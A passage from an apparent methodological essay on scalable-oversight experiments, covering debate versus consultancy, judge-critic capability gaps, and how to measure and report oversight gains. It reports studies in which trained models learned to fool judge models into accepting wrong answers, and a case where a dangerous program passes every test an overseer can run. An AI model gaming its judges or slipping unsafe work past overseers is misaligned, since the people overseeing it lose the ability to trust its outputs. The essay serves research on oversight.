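| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed gains as large as three to five points. The gains on the puzzles are imprecise because there were only 120 puzzles. For the Claude pair, the plausible range is about 6 to 26 points.

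Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than under consultancy, and they rejected right ones about as often. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues had also found no benefit from three rounds over one. But in their 2026 training experiments, a second round largely made up for a weakened judge, so whether one round is enough may depend on the gap.

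### The two conditions for a gain

The difference in solving ability between the models in a pair doesn't explain which pairs gained. The larger Qwen pair gained 14 points with a difference of 8.5 percentage points, while the smaller Qwen pair gained nothing even though its difference was larger, at 13.2.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the three pairs with a gain from the two without one. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones when the judge sees the solution alone. In the two pairs without a gain, critic and judge were about equal at this. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just reporting them. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge worked through the problem for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31% under debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, this share fell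 from 67% to 53%. For the judges in the three pairs with a gain, it was at least 88% under both protocols.

These conditions are plausible, but Elasky and colleagues present them as a hypothesis, and five pairs are few. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so these data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The requirement for a better critic is also nearly a matter of arithmetic. In the successful pairs, the judges ended up within three points of the critic's own score, and a judge that ends up where the critic is must gain roughly the critic's lead.

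The requirement that judges check the critic's claims seems at odds with an earlier result from Kenton and colleagues, who found that asking judges to reason in writing before the verdict either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. They guessed that weak judges followed their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. The judges of 2026 are much more capable, which may fully explain the difference. If so, checking helps only judges who are good enough at it, and a person facing a superhuman critic might not be.

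These experiments hide nothing from the judge, so they avoid the upward bias of hidden text, but a related bias remains. A critic can prove an error by pointing to a failing input or a mismatch with an example grid, which the judge can check in a few steps. A critic of a research plan may have no such proof to offer. Elasky and colleagues hope their result will carry over to tasks like that but say they haven't shown that it does. The critics were also free to give their honest opinion, so judges who relied on them did well. The study can't show what would happen if the critics had been trained to mislead.

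### Does debate work best with a medium-sized gap?

One hypothesis is that debate helps most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak. The results of Kenton and colleagues on closed tasks fit this. Debate did worse than direct answering for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and for Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as strong as the debaters. The only gain was for judges between these two. Kenton and colleagues suspected that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn anything useful from the debates, and that they could learn little about oversight from Gemini Pro 1.5 because it had no disadvantage. They considered the two judges in the middle the most informative.

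Excluding a judge with no disadvantage makes sense, but it is harder to justify excluding the weakest judge, because it faced the largest gap and people expect a larger gap with superhuman AI.

A peak in the middle needs no special theory. Suppose the judge alone scores $j$, the critic scores $c$, and the judge manages to take up a share $u$ of the critic's lead:

$$\text{gain} = u \times (c - j)$$

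Suppose a critic scores 85. A judge who scores 83 without help can gain only 2 points, even by closing the whole gap. A judge who scores 70 and closes 80% of the gap gains 12. A judge who scores 55 but can follow only a tenth of the critic's argument, and so closes a tenth of the gap, gains 3. The middle judge gains the most because the strong judge has little left to learn from the critic and the weak judge can't follow most of the argument.

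The evidence supports the first half of this better than the second. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the debates between the larger Qwen models, leaving every solution and argument unchanged. They also tried simpler instructions for the judge. Gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
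| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 as the judge approached the critic's level. This is the clearest case in either study where only the size of the gap changed. Debate scores barely moved, and the gain shrank entirely because the baseline improved. Rewording the judge's instructions also halved the gain, to 7.3 points, with the same models. The original wording told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which seems to have made the smaller judge reject good solutions. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 the sounder estimate for this pair, and it is the low end of the 7 to 16 points they report.

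Evidence that a judge can be too weak to benefit would come from replacing the judge with weaker and weaker ones until the gain disappeared. Neither study did this with fixed transcripts. The smallest Qwen judge isn't an example of too wide a gap, because its critic was no better than it was at marking solutions. The pair with by far the largest difference in solving ability, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gained as much as the larger Qwen pair. The main evidence is therefore Gemma 7B, along with the small open models that Carro and colleagues tested.

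If the peak is real, it biases results upward. A researcher who adjusts the gap until debate shows a clear effect will settle near the peak, while a superhuman system would probably lie well beyond it. The critic's lead would then be enormous, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on $u$. Kenton and colleagues call it a key uncertainty whether people will be able to follow and judge the arguments of superhuman AI. No experiment that pairs two present-day models can measure $u$ for people.

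### What else changes with the gap

When researchers switch from one kind of gap to another, they usually change the questions too. Stories, logic puzzles and programs differ in length, difficulty and how easy a wrong answer is to defend. In PrOntoQA, for instance, the wrong answer is the right chain of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped. Any of these differences could change the result, even if the change in the judge's handicap had no effect.

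Starting accuracy is the most obvious problem. A protocol that always corrects half of a judge's mistakes would add 25 points for a judge who starts at 50%, as with a hidden story, but only 10 for one who starts at 80% on a familiar exam. Hiding a text doesn't guarantee a low start. Kenton and colleagues note that models probably already know many of the facts behind the BoolQ questions. Starting accuracy also doesn't explain every difference. In the Elasky experiments, the judges in both Qwen pairs scored about 69 with consultancy, and only one of them benefited from debate.

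The effect of adding a second consultant to the baseline can also differ. With hidden stories, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports 68% accuracy with one consultant and 77% with debate. The judge did nearly as well as with debate when it read arguments for both answers from advisers who couldn't see each other's arguments. Much of debate's lead therefore came from having evidence for each side, and the rebuttals added little. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant on the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge had no significant gain and the smaller one lost 5.6 points. But each of their consultants defended its own solution, so the second didn't have to oppose the first.

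Replacing a judge with a smaller model from another company may change its stylistic preferences as well as its ability. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would predict, and speculated that models prefer the style of their own family. Most of their judges came from the same company as the debaters.

Finally, answer keys vary in quality, and a bad one may hurt debate more. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the program alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faulty tests and vague instructions, and their review flagged problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Many of the programs marked wrong had followed the instructions. An experimenter who moved from stories to this dataset could easily have blamed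 the new kind of gap for debate's poor results.

### The same questions under every handicap

A cleaner experiment would use the same questions throughout and give each group of judges a different handicap. Questions about a company's annual report would suit this, because some answers take reading, some take arithmetic and some take knowledge of accounting. One group would not see the report, another would have it for only two minutes, a third would have no calculator, and a fourth would have no training in accounting. A small language model could serve as the fifth group.

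The researcher would adjust each handicap until unaided judges did equally well under each one, say 60% correct, so that differences in the gain reflected the kind of gap and not its size. All the groups would read the same debates. Debaters might argue differently with a judge who can open the report, so the researcher could run a second set in which the debaters know what the judge can see. Each group would also need an open consultancy baseline and a condition without the handicap.

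The study by Kenton and colleagues has parts of this design. Its judges all answered the same questions, so comparisons between judges within a family are fairly clean. It also uses GPQA both with and without an explanation that only the debaters can read, which comes close to comparing two kinds of gap on one set of questions. But the explanation also tells the debaters the right answer and the reasons for it, so any difference in the judge's score could come from that extra knowledge. With 128 questions, an accuracy of 70% also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

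The full design would need many more judgments. Detecting a gain from 70% to 77% takes about 640 judgments with the protocol and 640 without it. Detecting that the gain is seven points larger under one handicap than under another takes about twice as many in each of the four conditions, or roughly 5,000 for a single pair of handicaps. That is about ten times as many as Carro and colleagues collected from people. Collecting 5,000 judgments from models is easy, but a model can't stand in for the accountant, and the experiment should also test whether it can stand in for the layperson.

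## Measuring the gap and correcting for its bias

Few researchers can afford thousands of human judgments to compare two handicaps. A cheaper procedure, applied to one handicap, shows what kind of gap the experiment has created and which way its result probably errs. Someone reading a finished paper can look for the same five steps:

1. Measure the overseer's unaided score and the ceiling.
2. Return the handicap in doses and plot the unaided score at each dose.
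3. Split the questions by whether a short certificate exists.
4. Let the model optimise against the overseer.
5. Report a result for each group of questions.

### The unaided score and the ceiling

The unaided score should come from the same overseers who later use the protocol. Carro and colleagues did this by asking each judge for an answer before the debate instead of testing a separate group. The starting scores of their groups of human judges ranged from 41.3% to 52.0%, presumably by chance. The debate group finished at 57.6%, which is 16 points above its own starting score but only six points above the consultancy group's starting score. A study with a separate unaided group could have reported either gain. However, asking first may make people reluctant to change their answers.

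The starting point should also include anything the overseer would learn without hearing an argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol in which two strong models discuss a question and may change their answers, unlike debaters, who must defend fixed ones. They kept only the exam questions that exactly one of the two models initially got right. Small judge models averaged 19.6% when choosing alone from the full list of options, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after a discussion.

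Debate seems to have added 30 points. But the judges also learned which two answers the models had proposed, and a judge who tossed a coin between those would score 50%. Always siding with the model that did better on these questions would score 64.6%. The share of the gap that each protocol recovers, taking 100% as the ceiling, depends on which of these figures is the starting point:

| Starting point | Score | Recovered by debate | Recovered by discussion |
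|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, all options | 19.6% | 37% | 53% |
| Coin toss between the two proposed answers | 50% | −2% | 24% |
| Always trusting the better model | 64.6% | −44% | −7% |

The coin toss is probably the fairest starting point, since an overseer may not know which model is better. Discussion also did well in a follow-up where each model was right about half the time, scoring about 59% on average over the twelve combinations of judge, models and dataset, compared with 42% for debate. Still, in 605 of 607 cases, one judge accepted the answer the two models had agreed on. The gain came mostly from honest models correcting each other, and Jiang and colleagues say they assume the models reason honestly.

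The ceiling is harder to set when a task has no answer key, as in turning a client's wishes into a software specification. For such tasks, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) compares how well a model meets the user's intent when a non-expert supervises it and when an expert does. The expert assesses the final document rather than the finished software, because coding errors would distort the comparison.

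Uncertainty about the ceiling matters most when the gap is small. In an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training a model with debate recovered 45% of a gap of under five points, measured against a ceiling of 77.3%. If the ceiling were about 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same debate score would have recovered roughly two-thirds of the gap.

### Returning the handicap in doses

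An experimenter can remove a handicap gradually by allowing more minutes, restoring one tool at a time, or revealing a tenth of the text, then a quarter, then half, while the overseer works without the protocol. If the overseer's unaided accuracy rises to the ceiling, they lacked only labour or access, but if it levels off below the ceiling, they lacked understanding.

In this invented example, people answer questions about leases and about drug trials, and experts score 95% on both.

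| Minutes allowed | Lease questions | Drug-trial questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 55% |
| 10 | 68% | 63% |
| 30 | 84% | 70% |
| 90 | 95% | 72% |
| 240 | 95% | 72% |

With two minutes, both gaps are 40 points wide. More time closes the whole lease gap but only 17 points of the drug-trial gap. The other 23 points come from not understanding the material.

The curve also helps interpret a protocol's benefit. Suppose debate raises the two-minute score to 80% on both sets. On the leases, people could reach 80% alone in about 25 minutes, so debate saves them about 23 minutes. On the drug trials, 80% is above the plateau, so people couldn't reach it alone however long they worked. The drug-trial result is much better evidence about overseeing a system whose reasoning people can't follow.

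A plateau can be misleading if it appears only because people stop early, as many judges did in the one-turn debate experiment on QuALITY stories. A faulty answer key also creates a plateau, because nobody can score 95% when a tenth of the key is wrong. Experimenters should therefore record how long people work and have experts recheck the questions that everyone gets wrong.

The opposite error is also possible. With four hours and a search engine, a layperson may find the answer to an exam question on a website without understanding it, and the curve will reach the ceiling. A superhuman system's answers won't be on any website, so the doses should exclude sources that state the answer.

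A human overseer can supply a whole curve in one sitting by writing down a provisional answer at each interval. Getting a curve from a weak model is harder. The experimenter can allow it more reasoning or more tools, but beyond that can only swap it for a larger model, which changes the overseer rather than the resources it has.

### Splitting the questions by certificate

Next, the experimenter sorts the questions by whether a certificate, a short piece of evidence, settles them. To test this, someone with full access can mark the shortest passage that decides the question, and the experimenter can show only that passage to new overseers. If they nearly always answer correctly, the question has a certificate. For a program, the certificate might be an input that makes it fail. The experimenter should sort the questions before anyone reads the debates. Otherwise, the experimenter may decide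 that a question has a certificate because one debater happened to quote well.

Suppose an experiment produced the following results. The numbers are invented, and both groups have the same unaided score and ceiling to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | All questions | Quotable answer (60%) | No quotable answer (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| With the protocol | 80% | 90% | 65% |
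| Ceiling | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Gap recovered | 62.5% | 87.5% | 25% |

The overall figure is (80 − 55) / (95 − 55) = 62.5%. It is (90 − 55) / 40 = 87.5% for the quotable questions and (65 − 55) / 40 = 25% for the rest.

The single figure is not accurate for either group of questions. Of the 25 points that the protocol added overall, 21 came from questions that one quotation could settle. The figure also depends on the mix of questions, which the experimenter chose. If one quotation could have settled only 10% of the questions, the same protocol would have scored 67.5% and recovered 31% of the gap. At 90%, it would have recovered 81%.

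The overall score can also favour the wrong protocol. Suppose a rival recovers half the gap on every question, so it scores 75% on both groups. It loses overall, 75% to 80%, but wins by ten points on the questions without a quotable answer. A researcher who expects superhuman systems to give few quotable reasons should prefer the rival, but couldn't tell this from the totals.

To correct for the mix, the researcher weights each group's result by the share of questions it is expected to make up in actual use. Nobody knows these shares for superhuman AI, so it is more honest to report both results and let readers apply their own estimates. Each group's recovery should also be calculated from its own unaided score and ceiling. If the unaided scores had been 60% on the quotable questions and 47.5% on the others, the overall unaided score would still be 55%, but the recoveries would be 86% and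 37%.

### Letting the model optimise against the overseer

The scores so far come from a model that hasn't learned what this overseer gets wrong. Training against an overseer can teach a model to exploit the overseer's mistakes, so the experimenter should measure how often the overseer accepts wrong answers before and after such training.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small language models on school maths problems, with rewards from a fixed judge model that saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers before training, then tracked the share of wrong answers it accepted. For the smaller trainee, a judge with three billion parameters accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at the start and 86% late in training, while a judge with seven billion parameters went from 16% to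 47%. Neither judge would have looked especially weak in a test that didn't involve training a model against it.

The trainees wrote fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as correctly listing 5, 8 and 28 pictures and then giving their sum as 31. Across twelve pairings of trainee and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points.

Wang also trained the models on the correct answers, a control that step 4 needs. The larger trainee improved by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under a judge was due to the judge. The smaller one made no detectable gain even with correct answers, so we can't conclude anything about the judges from its flat accuracy. The study is small, with one task and at most four runs per pairing, and an AI model did the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction.

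Researchers who lack the resources to train the model can have it write many drafts and keep the one the overseer likes best, though this applies less pressure than training does. When the overseers are human, researchers will usually have to train the model against an automated stand-in and then show people the results. The stand-in should see what the people see, including the source.

### Reporting a result for each group

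The final report should give results for each group of questions, before and after optimisation, and separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Right and wrong answers need separating because accepting a wrong answer rewards a model for bad work, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Elasky and colleagues show that an overall score can hide large differences in how debate helps. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the F1 score for spotting wrong solutions rose by 21 to 25 points on a scale of 100, while the score for recognising right ones rose by only 4 to 7. Two of the judges had been approving too many wrong solutions, and debate mainly led them to reject more. Claude Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right solutions, and its largest change was to accept more of them.

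Splitting the results into groups makes each group's score less precise. If 400 judgments are split evenly into four groups, each has 100, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Researchers should choose a few splits in advance, because trying twenty and reporting the one that shows a gain misleads readers more than reporting only the total.

### Reducing the gap to one number

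Theories of oversight often express the whole gap as a single quantity. Jiang and colleagues give each model a capability $\kappa$ and assume that accuracy without help is an increasing function of it:

$$\text{Acc}_J = f(\kappa_J), \qquad \text{Acc}_i = f(\kappa_i)$$

Here $J$ is the judge and $i$ is either of the two stronger models. A gap exists if $\kappa_J$ is smaller than the larger of the two models' capabilities. With this definition, one can prove, among other results, that weak judges do better with discussion than with debate if the models' confidence is reasonably accurate.

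Jiang and colleagues argue that hiding information is a poor proxy for a gap in capability, but their definition of capability doesn't distinguish a lack of information from a lack of ability. Someone who hasn't read a story and someone who can't follow pharmacology may both be guessing, so both have a capability of zero. Jiang and colleagues then assume that a judge's chance of picking the right side in a debate falls to one half as capability falls to zero. That may be true of the pharmacology, but people judging debates about stories they hadn't read were right 84% to 88% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply to overseers who only lack information.

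A single number for the gap also leaves out which questions each party can answer. In the exam experiment by Bowman and colleagues, unaided people and the model scored the same, so there was no gap by this definition. Yet people did much better with the model's help, probably because they and the model knew different things.

Other definitions separate solving a problem from judging a solution. Engels and colleagues rate each role separately, and Wang compares the trainee's solving accuracy, $a$, with the judge's AUC. The AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.

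$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1 - \text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{a}{1 - a}$$

A larger advantage means a stronger judge relative to the trainee, so the judge should take longer to fool. In one comparison, however, a judge with an advantage of 2.40 took about 26 training steps to start accepting half of the additional wrong answers it could be fooled by, while one with an advantage of 1.49 took about 90. The second judge and its trainee were both better in absolute terms, but these differences cancel out in the formula.

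The judge's own AUC predicted the eventual depth of the hacking better than the gap did, but with only twelve pairings of judge and trainee, this could be chance. In all but one pairing, the judge was at least as large as the trainee, whereas the overseer of a superhuman system would be the weaker of the two.

A different objection is that some failures don't depend on the size of the gap. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contrasts the approach of Engels and colleagues, which predicts how oversight degrades as the gap widens, with a theory of what oversight can't certify at any gap. Suppose an overseer can only run a fixed set of tests, and a safe program and a dangerous one both pass them all. A model could submit the dangerous program, and the overseer would have no grounds to reject it, whether the model was slightly or vastly cleverer. Raising the overseer's rating helps only if it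 adds a test that distinguishes the two programs.

Single numbers are still useful for ordering experiments and plotting trends, but two experiments with the same number may not be equally hard. The agent score difference can be calculated without choosing how often an adviser lies, but it also averages over questions, so it should be split by certificate in the same way.

### Choosing an overseer and a model with FindTheFlaws

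General benchmarks are a poor guide to which model should oversee which. Carro and colleagues used them to choose judge models, and the larger judges could already answer about 85% to 93% of the questions. A more direct method is to measure how well each candidate finds errors.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of long solutions. Four cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and the Lojban language. Experts have confirmed which solutions are right and, for most of the flawed ones, marked or described the error. In the match task, a candidate model decides whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, it must also find the same error as the expert.

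Scores on the match task and on naming the error can differ sharply. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at the match task but worse at naming the error. A judge like that may reject a bad solution for the wrong reason, and its verdicts may be less reliable on harder questions. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program was correct, but for faulty reasons. The best model identified the fault in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%, though disagreement among the experts suggests that some cases are ambiguous.

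To set up an experiment, a researcher can run several models on a collection and look for three clearly separated levels of performance. The weakest model becomes the overseer, a middle one becomes the system it oversees, and the expert labels supply the correct answers. Recchia and colleagues found such a spread in the match task for programming and in the error-grading task for medicine and Lojban, among others. Llama 3.3 70B was often the weakest. For a debate, researchers can use the same test to check in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions, one of the conditions Elasky and colleagues propose.

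The medical collection also shows the danger of using one expert as the ceiling. On the match task, whose labels came from several clinicians, a single clinician had an F1 of 55 and the best model had 94. An overseer who reached 70 with help would appear to have passed the ceiling while still being far from matching the labels.

The rankings cover models from 2024 and 2025, so researchers will need to repeat them with newer ones. The best models had already matched or beaten the human experts on most collections, which leaves less room for a system that is better than the overseer but still makes mistakes. Experts or models wrote many of the errors deliberately, and a model trained to deceive may make different ones. A language model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may favour some styles of explanation.

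### Combining handicaps or isolating them

A superhuman system would probably be better than its overseer in many ways at once, so an experiment that combines handicaps is more realistic. An experiment with one handicap is easier to interpret, because a change in the score has only one likely cause. The choice matters because the effects don't simply add up, as in these invented results for questions about contracts:

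| Overseer | Unaided | With debate | Gap recovered (ceiling 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, five minutes | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| Layperson, no time limit | 65% | 70% | 20% |
| Layperson, five minutes | 55% | 58% | 9% |

Debate nearly removes the lawyer's time gap by pointing to the right clause. A hurried layperson gets the same pointer but can't interpret the clause. Researchers who tested only hurried lawyers would have expected far too much from debate, but if they had tested only hurried laypeople, they might have abandoned a protocol that works well for specialists.

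The questions also limit how much of a broad capability gap can affect an experiment's result. Carro and colleagues wrote questions that were simple in structure and hard only because they needed specialised knowledge, so a debater's advantage in long chains of reasoning had little chance to affect the outcome.

A reasonable compromise is to isolate handicaps while developing a protocol, then test it with all of them combined and lift one at a time. In the example, the hurried layperson scores 58% with debate. Lifting the time limit raises the score to 70%, while replacing the layperson with a lawyer raises it to 86%, so missing expertise is the main obstacle. With four handicaps, this final test takes five conditions, compared with sixteen for every possible combination.

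Weak models make this difficult because they differ from stronger ones in several ways at once. Wang added one judge that was smaller than its trainee, but it also came from a different model family and used a different chat format, so the result couldn't show the effect of size alone. Family can matter a great deal. Trained against three judges of seven or eight billion parameters, the smaller trainee learned to fool them on 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they had not accepted before training. Swapping one small judge for another of the same size may therefore change the result more than changing the protocol would.
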